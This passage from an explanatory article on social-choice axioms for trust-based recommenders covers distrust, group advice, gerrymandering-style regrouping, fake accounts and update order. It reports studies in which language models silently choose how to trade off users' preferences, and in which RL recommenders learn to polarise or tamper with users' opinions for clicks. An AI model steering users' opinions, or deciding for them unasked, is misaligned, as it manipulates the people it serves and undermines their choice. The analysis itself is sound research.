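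Andersen and colleagues propose a stronger axiom, no groupthink, to exclude this. If everyone in a set of undecided people gets +, most of the arrows leaving the set must point to people who vote + or are recommended +. If most of the arrows leaving such a set point to people who vote + or are recommended +, at least one member must get +. The same holds for −. The three friends can no longer all get +, because every arrow leaving their group points to a − voter.

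No rule satisfies this axiom on every directed network. On networks where all trust is mutual, only the minimum-cut rule satisfies it. This rule finds the smallest set of links whose removal would separate all the + voters from all the − voters. If several sets tie for smallest, it considers each of them. A user gets + if they stay connected to a + voter whichever set is removed, − if they stay connected to a − voter whichever set is removed, and 0 otherwise.

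A + voter, Ana, Ben and a − voter are linked in a line, in that order, and cutting any one of the three links separates the voters. Cutting the link between Ana and the + voter leaves her on the − side, while cutting either of the others leaves her on the + side, so she gets 0. Ben gets 0 for the same reason. The majority axiom also gives them both 0. The random-walk rule gives + to Ana and − to Ben because it depends on how close each of them is to the two voters.

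The "no groupthink" axiom is incompatible with scale invariance, because multiplying one member's arrows can change which side has most of the arrows leaving the group. A designer who wants extra protection therefore can't add it to the other list of axioms, which includes scale invariance.

The random-walk rule is compatible with a weaker form of transitivity. Sink transitivity applies only when nobody in groups A, B and C has outgoing arrows. A walk that reaches such a person stops there whether or not they vote, so its chance of ending in each group is fixed. Ana trusts A more than B exactly when her walk is more likely to end in A than in B, so she can't trust A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A.

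### Adding distrust

Under the random-walk rule, Ana can stop relying on a chatbot but can't say that she distrusts it. If Ben still uses it, its stance reaches her through him. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues extend the rule in *A novel approach to propagating distrust* so that an arrow can represent distrust as well as trust.

Each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1, with negative weights for distrust, and the sizes of a person's outgoing weights add up to at most 1. The person seeking advice has a trust score of 1. Everyone else's score is

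t_u = max(0, Σ_v t_v w_vu),

where w_vu is the weight of the arrow from v to u. The rule adds up the scores of the + voters, subtracts those of the − voters, and recommends the sign of the result. If distrust of someone equals or outweighs trust in them, their score is 0, and neither their vote nor their arrows have any effect.

Suppose the chatbot is a voter in the network and Ben relies entirely on it. Ana gives 0.2 of her weight to a + voter and 0.4 to Ben, and leaves 0.4 unused. The + voter scores 0.2 and the chatbot scores 0.4, so the recommendation to Ana matches the chatbot's side. If she uses the spare 0.4 to distrust the chatbot, its score falls to 0. The recommender then gives her + whichever side the chatbot takes, even though Ben still relies on it entirely.

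Borgs and colleagues argue against reversing the opinions of people Ana distrusts. They reject the maxim that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. In a long chain of people who each distrust the next, it would make the advice depend on whether the number of people was odd or even. They also warn against negating what spammers recommend, because spammers may say anything to get their way. If the recommender reversed distrusted opinions, a distrusted chatbot that wanted Ana to choose + could promote −.

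They prove that their system is the only one that satisfies six axioms. Under one of them, removing a person whom the user can't reach through trust arrows changes nothing, so a source that nobody trusts has no influence. This axiom comes closer to protecting users from a source they reject than any axiom of the original rule does. It helps only if the source is a visible node, since Ana can't direct distrust at a stance that a recommender adds in secret.

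Ignoring distrusted people also discards information. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that on two-sided topics, such as Democrats against Republicans, a distrusted person's support for one side may be a good reason to prefer the other. This is much less likely when choosing a doctor, their running example, but in an election the loss of information could be considerable.

### Are the axioms arbitrary?

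The theorem leaves a recommender no choice only if people accept its list of axioms. Andersen and colleagues concede that their choice of axioms is "to some extent arbitrary" and that others are possible. They reply that each axiom is desirable by itself, and that studying combinations yields useful insights and algorithms. This is a good defence of the research, but a weaker defence of using the list as a rule for real recommenders, because properties that are attractive separately may not be worth having together, as their own impossibility theorem illustrates.

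Lev and Tennenholtz go further and call their versions of symmetry, positive response and IIS imperative for any recommender based on a social graph. That seems too strong for IIS, because someone choosing a restaurant might reasonably want to know what strangers thought of it.

Some support for the random walk comes from a different problem. In liquid democracy, people can either vote on an issue or delegate their vote to someone they trust, who may delegate it again. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2023), in *Anonymous and Copy-Robust Delegations for Liquid Democracy*, study rules for deciding who ends up with each vote when people name several possible delegates in order of preference. They consider three axioms:

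- Anonymity means that the outcome depends on the structure of the network and not on names.
- Copy-robustness means that a person who votes directly instead of delegating doesn't change the total voting weight that they and their former representative hold. Otherwise, people could gain weight by pretending to decide for themselves while copying that representative.
- Confluence means that the routes votes take are consistent. If Ana's vote passes through Ben, it continues along the same route as Ben's own vote.

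No rule that gives each person's whole vote to one representative can satisfy all three axioms. A random-walk rule satisfies generalised versions of them by splitting votes. If all delegates have equal rank, it sends two-thirds of Ana's vote to her + voter and one-third to Ben's − voter, the same shares as before. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin don't show that it is the only rule that does this. Still, it satisfies two quite different lists of axioms, drawn up for different purposes, so it is less likely to be an artefact of either list.

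Neutrality is the axiom that best limits one-sided steering, but it isn't always desirable. If + stands for a true factual claim and Ana's friends all reject it, the random-walk rule recommends that she reject it too. A chatbot that told her the claim was true would fail the vote-swap test, because its answer would stay the same if her friends switched sides. Neutrality is much easier to defend when the choice depends on what people want, as with two candidates for mayor, though a voter may still want facts about the candidates that none of her friends know.

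Committing to a list of axioms early matters as much as choosing good ones. In the earlier example where Ana's three undecided friends had nine contacts between them, the recommendation was + under the majority-of-majorities rule and − under the random-walk rule. Both rules follow from axioms that sound reasonable. A company that chose its axioms after seeing how people had voted could often find a respectable list that gave the answer it wanted. The axioms could restrain the company only if it had to commit to them before seeing the votes.

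The theorem also applies only to advice with three possible values. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2009) criticise the earlier axiomatic work, which Tennenholtz had co-written, as extremely limited because it considered only binary systems and allowed them to be inconsistent. They propose axioms for graded recommendations. Their basic axioms lead to a class of systems rather than a single one, so a recommender that followed them would have some choice about what to tell Ana.

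## Why do the axioms conflict when advice goes to a group?

In November 2026, Zest Maps launched an AI concierge that people can add to a group chat when choosing a restaurant. It weighs the participants' tastes and suggests places meant to suit the whole group, according to *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (Laguilles, 2026). Some participants may be undecided in the same sense as Ana and Ben, with no view of their own, but they get the same answer as everyone else.

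Lev and Tennenholtz study this kind of joint advice. A group is any set of people in a voting network, and it can include both opinionated and undecided members. The rule gives the whole group a single recommendation of +, − or 0. People outside the group also matter because they influence its undecided members. Lev and Tennenholtz keep group versions of symmetry, positive response and IIS, and then ask how members' and outsiders' opinions should combine.

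### Three demands on joint advice

Two of the new axioms apply to star groups, where opinions reach each undecided member in a single step. An undecided member of a star group points to the group's opinionated members and to opinionated outsiders, and to nobody else. When the opinionated members all agree with one another, the three axioms come to this:

- **α-centripetal:** members count for more than outsiders. The group gets its opinionated members' side if no undecided member has more than α opposing outside contacts for each opinionated member of the group. Here α is greater than 1.
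- **(β, r)-centrifugal:** outsiders still count. The group gets the outsiders' side if every undecided member has at least β opposing outside contacts for each opinionated member. The number r restricts the axiom to groups without too many opinionated members. With r = 1, it covers a group that has one opinionated member and at least one undecided member.
- **Internal consistency:** if we divide a group into parts and every part gets the same recommendation, the whole group gets it too. This applies to all groups.

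β has to be larger than α, or the two star-group axioms could demand opposite answers for the same group. With α = 2 and β = 2.5, a lone + member outweighs two − outsiders but not three.

Each axiom seems reasonable when friends are choosing a restaurant. The people who will eat there should matter more than people who won't. But if nearly everyone an undecided friend knows had a terrible meal there, the group should hear about it. And if both halves of the group would choose the same place separately, it would be odd to send them somewhere else together.

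### The impossibility proof

Lev and Tennenholtz prove that no rule can satisfy all of these axioms. Their restaurant example uses α = 2, β = 2.5 and r = 1. Suppose Dan and Eve want to go to a particular restaurant (+), while their friends Ana, Ben and Cleo are undecided. Each of these three points to Dan, Eve and four acquaintances of their own who dislike the place (−).

1. **Advise all five together.** The group has two + members, and each undecided member has four − outsiders among their contacts. Four is no more than 2 × 2, so the centripetal axiom gives the group +.
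2. **Advise them in two parts, Dan with Ana, and Eve with Ben and Cleo.** Ana still points to Eve, but Eve is now an outsider. Lev and Tennenholtz's version of positive response has a clause that Andersen and colleagues don't use, which lets a + contact and a − contact cancel. Eve cancels one of Ana's − acquaintances, leaving three against one + member, Dan. Three is more than 2.5, so the centrifugal axiom gives this part −. Dan cancels one of Ben's acquaintances and one of Cleo's in the same way, so the other part also gets −.
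3. **Put the parts back together.** Both parts got −, so internal consistency gives the whole group −. But it already got +.

The paper's drawing gives each undecided friend three − acquaintances instead of four. The argument works with four, but with three, only two would remain after the cancellation, too few for β = 2.5.

The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose n members are +, and we put one in each part with enough undecided people to satisfy r. For the whole group to get +, each undecided person can have at most αn acquaintances who are −. For every part to get −, each undecided person needs at least β + (n − 1) such acquaintances, because the + members in other parts cancel n − 1 of them. With the numbers above and n = 2, each undecided person must have between 3.5 and 4 acquaintances who are −. For any α above 1, αn grows faster than n, so a contradiction is always possible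 when n is large enough. If α were 1, this construction would fail for every β above 1.

The proof works because Dan and Eve have more influence inside the group than outside it. Splitting them up makes each an outsider to the other's part of the group, so their combined influence falls even though nobody's opinions or contacts have changed.

### Choosing the groups can mean choosing the answer

If a recommender satisfies the centripetal and centrifugal axioms but not internal consistency, whoever chooses whether it advises the five friends as one group or in parts can decide where they eat. This reading of the proof is again an inference.

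| How the friends are grouped | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| All five together | + |
| Dan and Ana; Eve, Ben and Cleo | − for both parts |
| Dan, Eve and Ana; Ben and Cleo | + for the first part, − for the second |

In the last row, Ana gets + because she is with both people who want the restaurant, while Ben and Cleo get − because more of their contacts oppose it. The recommender can therefore give Ana either answer without a hidden stance, while applying the same rule to the same opinions. Someone who checked each recommendation separately would find that it followed the two axioms.

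The vote-swap test from the previous section wouldn't detect this steering. If a tester swaps the votes and keeps the groups the same, every recommendation flips, as neutrality requires. To detect it, the tester would have to keep the votes fixed and change the groups.

Friends usually decide who is in a group chat, so whoever creates the chat may be the one who can steer the advice. A platform has more control when it forms the groups itself, for example by dividing a large party into tables or choosing which players get a joint recommendation for an online game.

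Researchers have studied the same problem in elections for decades. In *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition*, Erdélyi (2014) traces the study of electoral "control" to a 1992 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, whose forms of control included dividing voters into groups to set the outcome. Erdélyi considers the standard partition models quite far from the situations they are meant to capture, and proposes versions with parts of nearly equal size, more than two parts, or people who must stay together. Those restrictions also seem natural for friends and families, and would leave a recommender fewer groupings to choose from.

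*Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein, 2018) proves that dividing a social network into districts that favour a chosen candidate is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a simple greedy algorithm often succeeded in simulations on random networks where similar people tend to be linked.

People can also manipulate recommendations by switching groups. *Reverse Gerrymandering*, by Lev and Lewenberg, studies people who move between fixed groups, such as the divisions of a company, to gain as much influence as possible. In the restaurant example, Eve could ask to join Dan and Ana, which would change their group's recommendation from − to +.

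### Which axiom should go?

Lev and Tennenholtz regard internal consistency as the easiest axiom to give up. There is a good case for dropping it if the only aim is good advice. A group is more than a collection of smaller groups, and two people who want the same thing may reasonably have more influence in the same group than in separate ones.

Internal consistency seems to be the most important of the three axioms for preventing steering. It is the only one that constrains how a group's advice can differ between groupings, and without it the recommender can choose the answer by regrouping users, as the table shows. Without the centripetal axiom, outsiders could count for as much as members. Dan and Eve might dislike that, but it wouldn't let anyone choose the answer by regrouping them.

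However, internal consistency offers limited protection because it applies only when all the parts get the same recommendation. Suppose nine people have firm opinions, four for + and five for −, and the decision goes to whichever side wins more groups of three. An organiser who favours + can put two + people in each of two groups and three − people in the last. The + side then wins two groups to one, although most people oppose it. Because the groups get different recommendations, internal consistency does not restrict the recommendation to all nine.

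### The group random-walk rule

Lev and Tennenholtz avoid the conflict by using a different list of axioms, which only one rule satisfies. Instead of the conflicting axioms, the list relies on trust propagation and scale invariance, which also appear in the theorem for individuals, and on a new axiom called proportional inclusiveness. In effect, this axiom gives every member an equal share in the group's recommendation, and an undecided member's share passes to the people they point to in proportion to their arrows.

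The only rule left is a group version of the random walk. Pick a member at random and start the walk from them. If they are opinionated, it ends immediately. The group gets whichever opinion the walk is more likely to end at. Because each member is equally likely to be picked, this is the same as adding up the members' positions and taking the sign:

recommendation = sign of Σ r(v), summed over the members v.

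The paper's printed definition instead takes the sign of each member's position before adding, but its uniqueness proof and one of its examples add the positions themselves. In that example, three members contribute 1, 0 and −2/5. Their signs add up to 0, so the printed definition gives no recommendation. Their positions add up to 3/5, so the other version gives +. The proof supports the version that adds positions, and the rest of this section uses that version.

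Proportional inclusiveness is the reason the values matter and not only their signs. Suppose the first member is a + voter, the second relies equally on + and − voters, and the third has ten contacts, three for + and seven for −. If each member has ten units of influence to pass on, the first passes all ten to +, the second five to each side, and the third three to + and seven to −. The total is 18 for + and 12 for −. Counting only signs would let the third member's mild lean towards − cancel the first member's firm support for +.

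This version of the theorem has to drop the clause that lets a + contact and a − contact cancel, because the rule violates it. Suppose Ana relies on a single − voter, so her position is −1, and Ben relies on three + voters and one − voter, so his is 1/2. Their positions add up to −1/2, so the recommendation is −. If Ana gains one + contact and one − contact, her position rises to −1/3 and the total becomes 1/6, so the recommendation changes to +. The uniqueness proof never uses the clause, so the result holds without it.

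### What the rule gives up

The rule is internally consistent because it adds values, so if every part of a group has a positive total, the whole group does too. In the restaurant example, Ana, Ben and Cleo each point to two + friends and four − acquaintances, so each has a position of −1/3.

| Group | Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 | + |
| Dan and Ana | 2/3 | + |
| Eve, Ben and Cleo | 1/3 | + |

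Both parts now agree with the whole because the rule breaks the centrifugal axiom, which requires both parts to get − at these settings.

The rule also fails the centripetal axiom for any α above 1 when the group has enough undecided members. If there were seven undecided friends like Ana instead of three, the total would be 2 − 7/3, or −1/3, and the group would get −. But each undecided friend would still have only four − acquaintances against two + members, so the axiom with α = 2 would require +. The rule does satisfy the axiom at α = 1, because an undecided member with no more − contacts than + contacts can't have a negative position.

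The rule still gives opinionated members a considerable advantage. Dan contributes +1 to the total, while Ana contributes only −1/3 because her contacts disagree, so outvoting him takes more than three people like her. The group gets + even though three of the five friends lean towards −. Undecided people count as much as opinionated ones only if everyone they rely on agrees, so joint advice can shift an undecided person towards whatever their most opinionated companions want.

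### Steering a group with a small bias

A group can be much easier to steer than its members. In the original network, Ana is at 1/3 and Ben at −1/3, so if they ask for joint advice, their positions cancel and they get 0. If both use the chatbot described earlier, with attention weight 0.2 and stance u, their positions become u/3 + 2/7 and u/3 − 2/7, which add up to 2u/3.

Any nonzero stance by the chatbot now decides the joint recommendation. A stance of 0.01 is enough to give both Ana and Ben + when they ask together, whereas the chatbot needed a stance above 6/7 to change Ben's advice to + when they asked separately. The joint recommendation would be harder to steer under the printed definition, because Ana's + and Ben's − would cancel until the chatbot's stance rose above 6/7 or fell below −6/7.

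This sensitivity comes from the exact balance between Ana and Ben, which would be rare in a large group. But a group is also most likely to ask for help when a decision is close.

Including people with firm opinions makes the group harder to steer. If Ana's + voter joins the group, the total becomes 1 + 2u/3, which is positive even if the chatbot argues for − as strongly as possible. Inviting Ben's − voter instead guarantees −. Whoever sends the invitations therefore controls the recommendation, and the chatbot cannot change it.

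### When nobody has chosen the rule

A real chatbot asked to settle a group's plans may not follow any published rule. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested what three language models do when two sensible rules give different answers. One rule picks the option with the highest total rating. The other, called least misery, picks the option whose lowest rating is highest, to avoid leaving anyone very unhappy.

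The group random-walk rule resembles the highest-total rule, which can give a different result from least misery in the restaurant example. With seven undecided friends at −1/3 and Dan and Eve at +1, the total is negative, so the highest-total rule gives −. Least misery gives + because the people worst off under + are the undecided friends, who only mildly oppose it, whereas − would leave Dan and Eve with an option they strongly oppose.

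Du gave the models two users' ratings of five options, some randomly generated and some taken from real film ratings. For each source, the two rules gave different results on 600 sets of ratings. When the prompt didn't specify who should choose the rule, the models nearly always picked one option without asking. The table shows how often they did so, and how often they picked the option with the highest total.

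| Model | Picked one option | Highest total, random ratings | Highest total, film ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 95.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 43.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 59.2% | 60.9% |

Nearly all the other picks matched least misery. All three models applied both rules perfectly when told which to use, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the differences. The compromise a group gets therefore depends partly on the model it asks. It also depends on chance, because repeating the same prompt changed the pick in 8% of cases for GPT, 20.4% for Claude and 10% for Qwen.

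A developer could steer groups by making a model favour whichever rule suited a sponsor's restaurant, and each recommendation would still look like a fair compromise. The evidence here doesn't show that any company is doing this. The experiment covers only pairs of users with explicit ratings, so larger groups that state their preferences in ordinary conversation might get different results.

Users could take back much of this control with one instruction. When the models were instructed not to decide how to trade off the two users' preferences, GPT picked an option in only one of 1,200 conflicts, and Claude and Qwen never did. Instead, they almost always explained which option each approach would favour and asked the user to choose an approach. When both users had the same favourite, so there was nothing to trade off, GPT still recommended it every time, Claude 98.5% of the time and Qwen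 82.8%.

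## What manipulation remains possible when the axioms hold?

The axioms determine what advice a recommender must give on a particular network, but not the network itself. Users can try to change it by lying about their votes or creating fake accounts. The recommender can influence who follows whom, choose whom to advise first, and decide whose opinions count. The random-walk rule resists the users' methods much better than the recommender's. To limit the recommender, this section proposes three extra axioms that don't come from the literature.

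### Fake accounts and false links

Andersen and colleagues define incentive compatibility for groups of users who want other people to choose a particular side. If a group favours +, its members must not be able to raise anyone else's recommendation above what it would be if every member voted + and reported their trust honestly. The same rule applies in reverse to groups that favour −. A group may create any number of fake accounts, choose every arrow from its real and fake members, and have each of these members vote either way or not at all, but it can't change arrows from honest people.

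The random-walk rule passes this test. The group can't affect a walk from an honest user until the walk reaches one of the group's members, and the best result it can then get is for the walk to end there at a + vote. Suppose Ana's + voter wants to win Ben over. A walk from Ben reaches that voter with probability 1/3 and the − voter with probability 2/3. If the + voter withholds his vote and points to a thousand fake + accounts, the same third of walks end at +, so Ben stays at −1/3. Pointing to real people would only risk sending some of those walks to the − voter.

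Personalised PageRank fails because its walk continues past voters and every visit counts. Suppose Ana's + voter creates one fake + account, and the two accounts point only to each other. A walk that reaches either account alternates between them until it restarts at Ben. With a restart probability of 0.2, the average number of visits to + accounts between restarts rises from 0.19 to 0.95, while visits to the − voter stay at 0.48. Ben's recommendation therefore changes from − to +, as it would in this network for any restart probability below 1/3.

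The gain from such loops is limited. Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues (2018) show in *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* that someone who takes over an account can multiply its score by at most about 1 divided by the restart probability, because the walk eventually escapes by restarting. With a restart probability of 0.2, that is a factor of five, which the + voter achieves with a single fake account. The paper also shows that a ranking with no trusted starting point offers no protection, because a spammer could copy the whole network and the ranking could not distinguish the copy from the original. The random-walk rule avoids this because each user's walk starts from that user.

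Counting each account only once per walk isn't enough either. *MeritRank* (2022) finds that fake accounts can exploit a score based on the chance that a walk reaches an account before ending. If a recommender added up those chances over all + accounts, a walk through ten fake accounts would count ten times. The random-walk rule counts it once because the walk stops at the first voter. Deployed systems can have similar weaknesses. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) found that coordinated accounts could fabricate agreement in the core of the algorithm behind X's Community Notes. The team has since added protections.

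Incentive compatibility still allows exaggeration. If Ana is undecided but would like other people to choose +, she can vote + and raise Ben from −1/3 to 0. This doesn't count as manipulation under the definition, which assumes that everyone who favours + will vote +. The definition also doesn't cover a fake account that persuades honest people to follow it. A recommender that suggests accounts to follow could easily help such an account gain followers.

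### Choosing the links

Suppose the recommender persuades Ben to follow one more + account. As in the earlier example of adding links, his score rises from −1/3 to 0.2, so the advice he receives changes from − to +. Ana's score rises from 1/3 to 0.6. The recommender applies the random-walk rule correctly before and after the change, and the six axioms require it to recommend + to Ben on the new network.

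*Speaking of Opinions*, a review by Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), treats control of the network as its own form of manipulation, alongside advertising that acts on opinions directly. Such control is realistic, since people who switched on X's algorithm in the trial described earlier became more likely to follow conservative activists.

A recommender that promotes + can hardly go wrong by suggesting + accounts. Zhou and Zhang derive a formula for how much a new link between undecided person i and a + account raises the total of all undecided people's positions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gain is

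gain = s_i(1 − x_i)/(1 + g_i).

Here x_i is the person's current position. Suppose we added one unit of + support to that person's total without adding a contact to average over. Then s_i is the total rise in everyone's positions, and g_i is the rise in that person's own position. For Ben, x is 1/3 on this scale, s is 1 and g is 2/3, so the gain is 0.4, or 0.8 on the scale from −1 to +1. The gain can't be negative, because x_i can't exceed 1.

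Hiding an account can have an even larger effect. If the recommender hides the − voter from Ben and drops that link from the network, Ben relies only on Ana. Every walk from either of them then ends at her + voter, so both positions become +1. *Shaping opinions in social networks with shadow banning* (Chen and Zaman, 2024) reports simulations on real network structures in which a policy of hiding accounts could shift opinions in a chosen direction and still appear neutral.

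For example, if Ana has two + voters instead of one, she is at 0.6 and Ben is at −0.2. The recommender could then hide one of the + voters from Ana and the − voter from Ben. This looks even-handed because it hides one account on each side, but it moves both users to +1.

An axiom could close this gap by requiring that advice depend only on links users chose without the recommender's help, and that a link still count after the recommender hides the account it leads to. The random-walk rule can satisfy this axiom if the recommender ignores the links it suggested and restores the ones it hid before running the rule. Ben would then go back to −1/3.

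Under this axiom, though, a new user who found all their contacts through suggestions would get 0, even if they had come to trust those people. It could also be hard to decide which links the recommender had influenced. Bredereck and Elkind (2017), in *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks*, describe a Facebook user, Alice, who sees a friend's comment on a post by David, whom she once met at a party, and adds David as a friend. Facebook never suggested him, but she might not have added him if it hadn't shown her the comment.

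The axiom would also rule out protective suggestions. *Disabling External Influence in Social Networks via Edge Recommendation* (2017) assumes that an outsider has influenced some users in order to shift the opinion a network will settle on. The platform responds by recommending links that move that opinion back towards its original value. Whether this counts as protection or steering depends on whether the platform has correctly identified the outside influence.

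A milder version of the axiom would count a suggested link only after the user confirmed that they trusted the other person's judgement on the question. This fits the original theory better, because its arrows represent trust, and users can follow an account without trusting it. It would still allow some steering, since Ben might sincerely trust an account he would never have found by himself.

### Choosing whom to advise first

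The random-walk rule calculates everyone's advice from the same set of votes, but people ask for advice at different times. Once Ana accepts a + recommendation, the recommender may count her as a + voter when it advises Ben. Ben then has one + contact and one − contact, so he gets 0 instead of −. If the recommender advises Ben first and he accepts −, Ana gets 0 instead of +.

The effect is stronger if Ana and Ben trust each other more. If each has two arrows to the other and one to their own voter, their positions start at 1/5 and −1/5, and whoever gets advice first decides the advice for both.

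| Order of advice | Equal trust (Ana, Ben) | Double trust in each other (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | +, − | +, − |
| Ana first | +, 0 | +, + |
| Ben first | 0, − | −, − |

Bredereck and Elkind prove how much an organiser can achieve by choosing the order in which people update their opinions. They use the two-option majority model described earlier, where people switch only if most of their contacts disagree, but with all links running both ways. In one example network of six people, four start on the same side, and the order of updates can bring all six to either side.

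The best order for one side is easy to find. To promote +, the organiser first updates people on the − side who have a majority of + contacts, until none are left. Each switch to + can only encourage more switches to +, so making them early does no harm. The organiser then updates people on the + side who have a majority of − contacts, until nobody wants to switch. Nobody switches more than twice, so n people need at most 2n updates. Bredereck and Elkind prove that this order leaves as many people on the + side as any order that ends in a stable state, and that all such orders that do equally well leave the same people there.

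By contrast, deciding whether some order leads to a specific combination of final opinions is NP-complete. This hardness offers little protection against one-sided steering, because the goal of promoting + is to get as many people as possible to choose it, whoever they are.

The argument about early switches also applies to the random-walk rule if everyone accepts a recommendation of + or − and never changes their mind. Each new + voter can only raise other people's positions. A recommender that promotes + therefore maximizes the number of people who choose + by first advising those who would currently get +, recalculating after each acceptance, and leaving everyone else until last.

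Real recommenders have less control than this because users decide when to ask and may reject the advice. But Bredereck and Elkind point out that a platform can delay posts to influence the order of updates. *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks* (2014) studies networks where a suitable order can make the initial majority lose its majority. *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion in Few Steps*, by Bredereck, Jacobs and Kellerhals, extends the problem to more than two opinions and also finds that the outcome depends heavily on the order.

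Control over the update order isn't always harmful. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2022) simulated 20,000 groups of 11 people who compared four options, and tried all 46,080 possible update orders for each group. An organiser could only occasionally destroy or prevent a consensus, but could very often create or preserve one. This offers some reassurance about deliberate disruption, but less about a recommender that steers everyone towards agreeing on its own choice.

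An axiom against steering through order could require that if someone accepts the advice they get, nobody else's advice changes. Neighbourhood consensus already requires this for an undecided person whose contacts all agree. The new axiom would extend this requirement to everyone who gets + or −.

The random-walk rule is the only rule that satisfies the other six axioms, but it fails this one (see the table). A designer who insisted on the new axiom would therefore have to give up at least one of the others.

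Two of the alternative rules satisfy it on the networks for which they are defined, though neither is defined on every network. The majority-of-majorities rule treats a contact who is advised + like one who votes +, so nothing changes when that contact accepts the advice. Under the minimum-cut rule, a person who is advised + is already on the + side of every smallest cut, and the cuts stay the same if that person becomes a + voter. The majority-of-majorities rule, however, also breaks trust propagation.

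The random-walk rule fails because of rounding. Ana's position is 1/3, but accepting the + recommendation makes her a + voter at 1. If the recommender gave her 1/3 and she adopted that position, Ben would stay at (1/3 − 1)/2 = −1/3. But in an election, Ana eventually has to choose a side.

A simpler solution is to keep the random-walk rule but stop counting accepted advice as votes. The recommender would calculate everyone's advice from opinions that people formed without it, so Ana would get + and Ben would get −, whatever order they were advised in. It would need a record of who had already received advice, and that record could become outdated. If Ana later watched a debate and became a committed supporter of +, the record would have to be updated to show that her opinion was now her own. Otherwise, the recommender would wrongly continue to ignore it.

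### Deciding who has an opinion

The axioms also take it as given which users are + voters, − voters or undecided. A recommender that infers opinions from posts or purchases must decide this itself. Suppose Ben's − voter relies on nobody else, and the recommender decides that this voter's critical comment was too vague to count as a vote. The voter's position becomes 0, so b = a/2 and a = (1 + b)/2. Ana rises to 2/3 and Ben to 1/3, and both get +. If the recommender instead counts one of Ben's sceptical remarks as a − vote, Ana falls to 0.

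The vote-swap test described earlier can't detect this if the tester swaps the votes after the recommender has classified them. A better version of neutrality would require every classification to flip if everyone had posted the opposite opinion. This would prevent a recommender from requiring stronger evidence for − votes than for + votes, but it would still let the recommender count only recent posts in a week when + supporters happened to be more active.

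A manipulator can also influence an online poll by persuading some people to abstain. *Voter Participation Control in Online Polls* (De, Dey and Sanyal, 2025) studies a poll that people see only after a friend has taken part, so an abstention can also stop the poll from reaching others. De and colleagues prove that deciding whether a manipulator can make a chosen candidate win this way is NP-complete, even with two candidates and no limit on how many people the manipulator can persuade. An efficient method exists for tree-like networks with a fixed number of candidates. As before, the hardness result applies only to the worst case, and a single reclassification was enough to change Ben's advice.

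The recommender may also choose which question to ask. In an earlier example, three friends relied on one another in a circle, and Ana trusted the first more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. Suppose the first favours a Thai restaurant, the second an Indian one and the third a Greek one, and each has no view on the other two restaurants.

In Ana's advice, Thai therefore beats Indian, Indian beats Greek, and Greek beats Thai. A recommender can steer Ana to Thai by first comparing Indian with Greek, which eliminates Greek, and then comparing Indian with Thai. With a different first comparison, it could make either of the other restaurants win. Each comparison follows the random-walk rule.

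Transitivity would rule out this circle of preferences, but Andersen and colleagues gave up that axiom. A recommender can exploit its absence by choosing the questions, much as it could by choosing the groups for joint advice.

An axiom for this gap could require the recommender to count someone as a voter on a question only if they have stated an opinion on it, and to advise only on comparisons the user has chosen. The random-walk rule is compatible with both requirements because they restrict its inputs, not how it uses them.

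The first requirement would exclude many people who have firm opinions but never state them. If Ben's − voter keeps quiet, Ben gets +, just as he did when the recommender deliberately ignored that voter. The advice would then favour whichever side was more willing to speak up. The recommender could correct for this by inferring opinions, but it would then regain some of the power the axiom was meant to remove.

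Letting users choose the comparisons has fewer drawbacks when there are few options. Robert Siebelink, for example, had already chosen his comparison when he asked Claude for help. Someone who asked a chatbot to narrow down all 61 candidates for governor would let it choose which ones to compare and in what order.

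## Can a rule stop a recommender from aiming at changed opinions, and can compliance be checked?

Each of the extra axioms proposed above blocks one way a recommender can steer people, such as suggesting links or choosing whom to advise first. A system that learns to raise engagement may find other ways that nobody has listed. Designers could instead restrict the system's reward so that changing people's opinions never increases it, however the system changes them.

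### How engagement comes to reward a changed user

Suppose a feed scores a point each time Ben clicks. At his usual position of −1/3, he clicks on two-thirds of the posts that favour −. If he were at −0.8, he would click on 90% of them. Moving him there takes five provocative posts, of which he clicks on only 20%. Over 15 posts, the feed gets ten clicks whether it provokes him or leaves him alone. Over 30 posts, it gets 23.5 clicks if it provokes him and 20 if it leaves him alone.

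This can happen without any designer intending it. A reinforcement learning system tries actions and comes to favour those that raise its total reward, so it can end up provoking Ben simply because that scores better over 30 posts.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the general problem that a recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. For example, it might change what users like or drive away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive to do this hidden if it exists but doesn't affect what the system learns, for instance because the system gets no feedback on the later results of its actions.

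Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call the problem user tampering and give a test for it. A recommender exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it if recommendations never changed anyone's preferences.

They then simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 articles, drawn from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A moderate left-wing user starts with a 30% chance of clicking on a left-wing article, 25% on a centrist one and 10% on a right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The trained recommender first identified a user's side, then mostly showed articles from the opposing side, and switched to the user's own side for about the second half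 of the session. It did this to four of the five users; the fifth was a centrist, whom it had no way to polarise.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows only that a standard algorithm will find such an effect if it exists. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source, performed about as well. Tampering therefore gained little in this simulation, but the algorithm still learned to tamper every time they retrained it.

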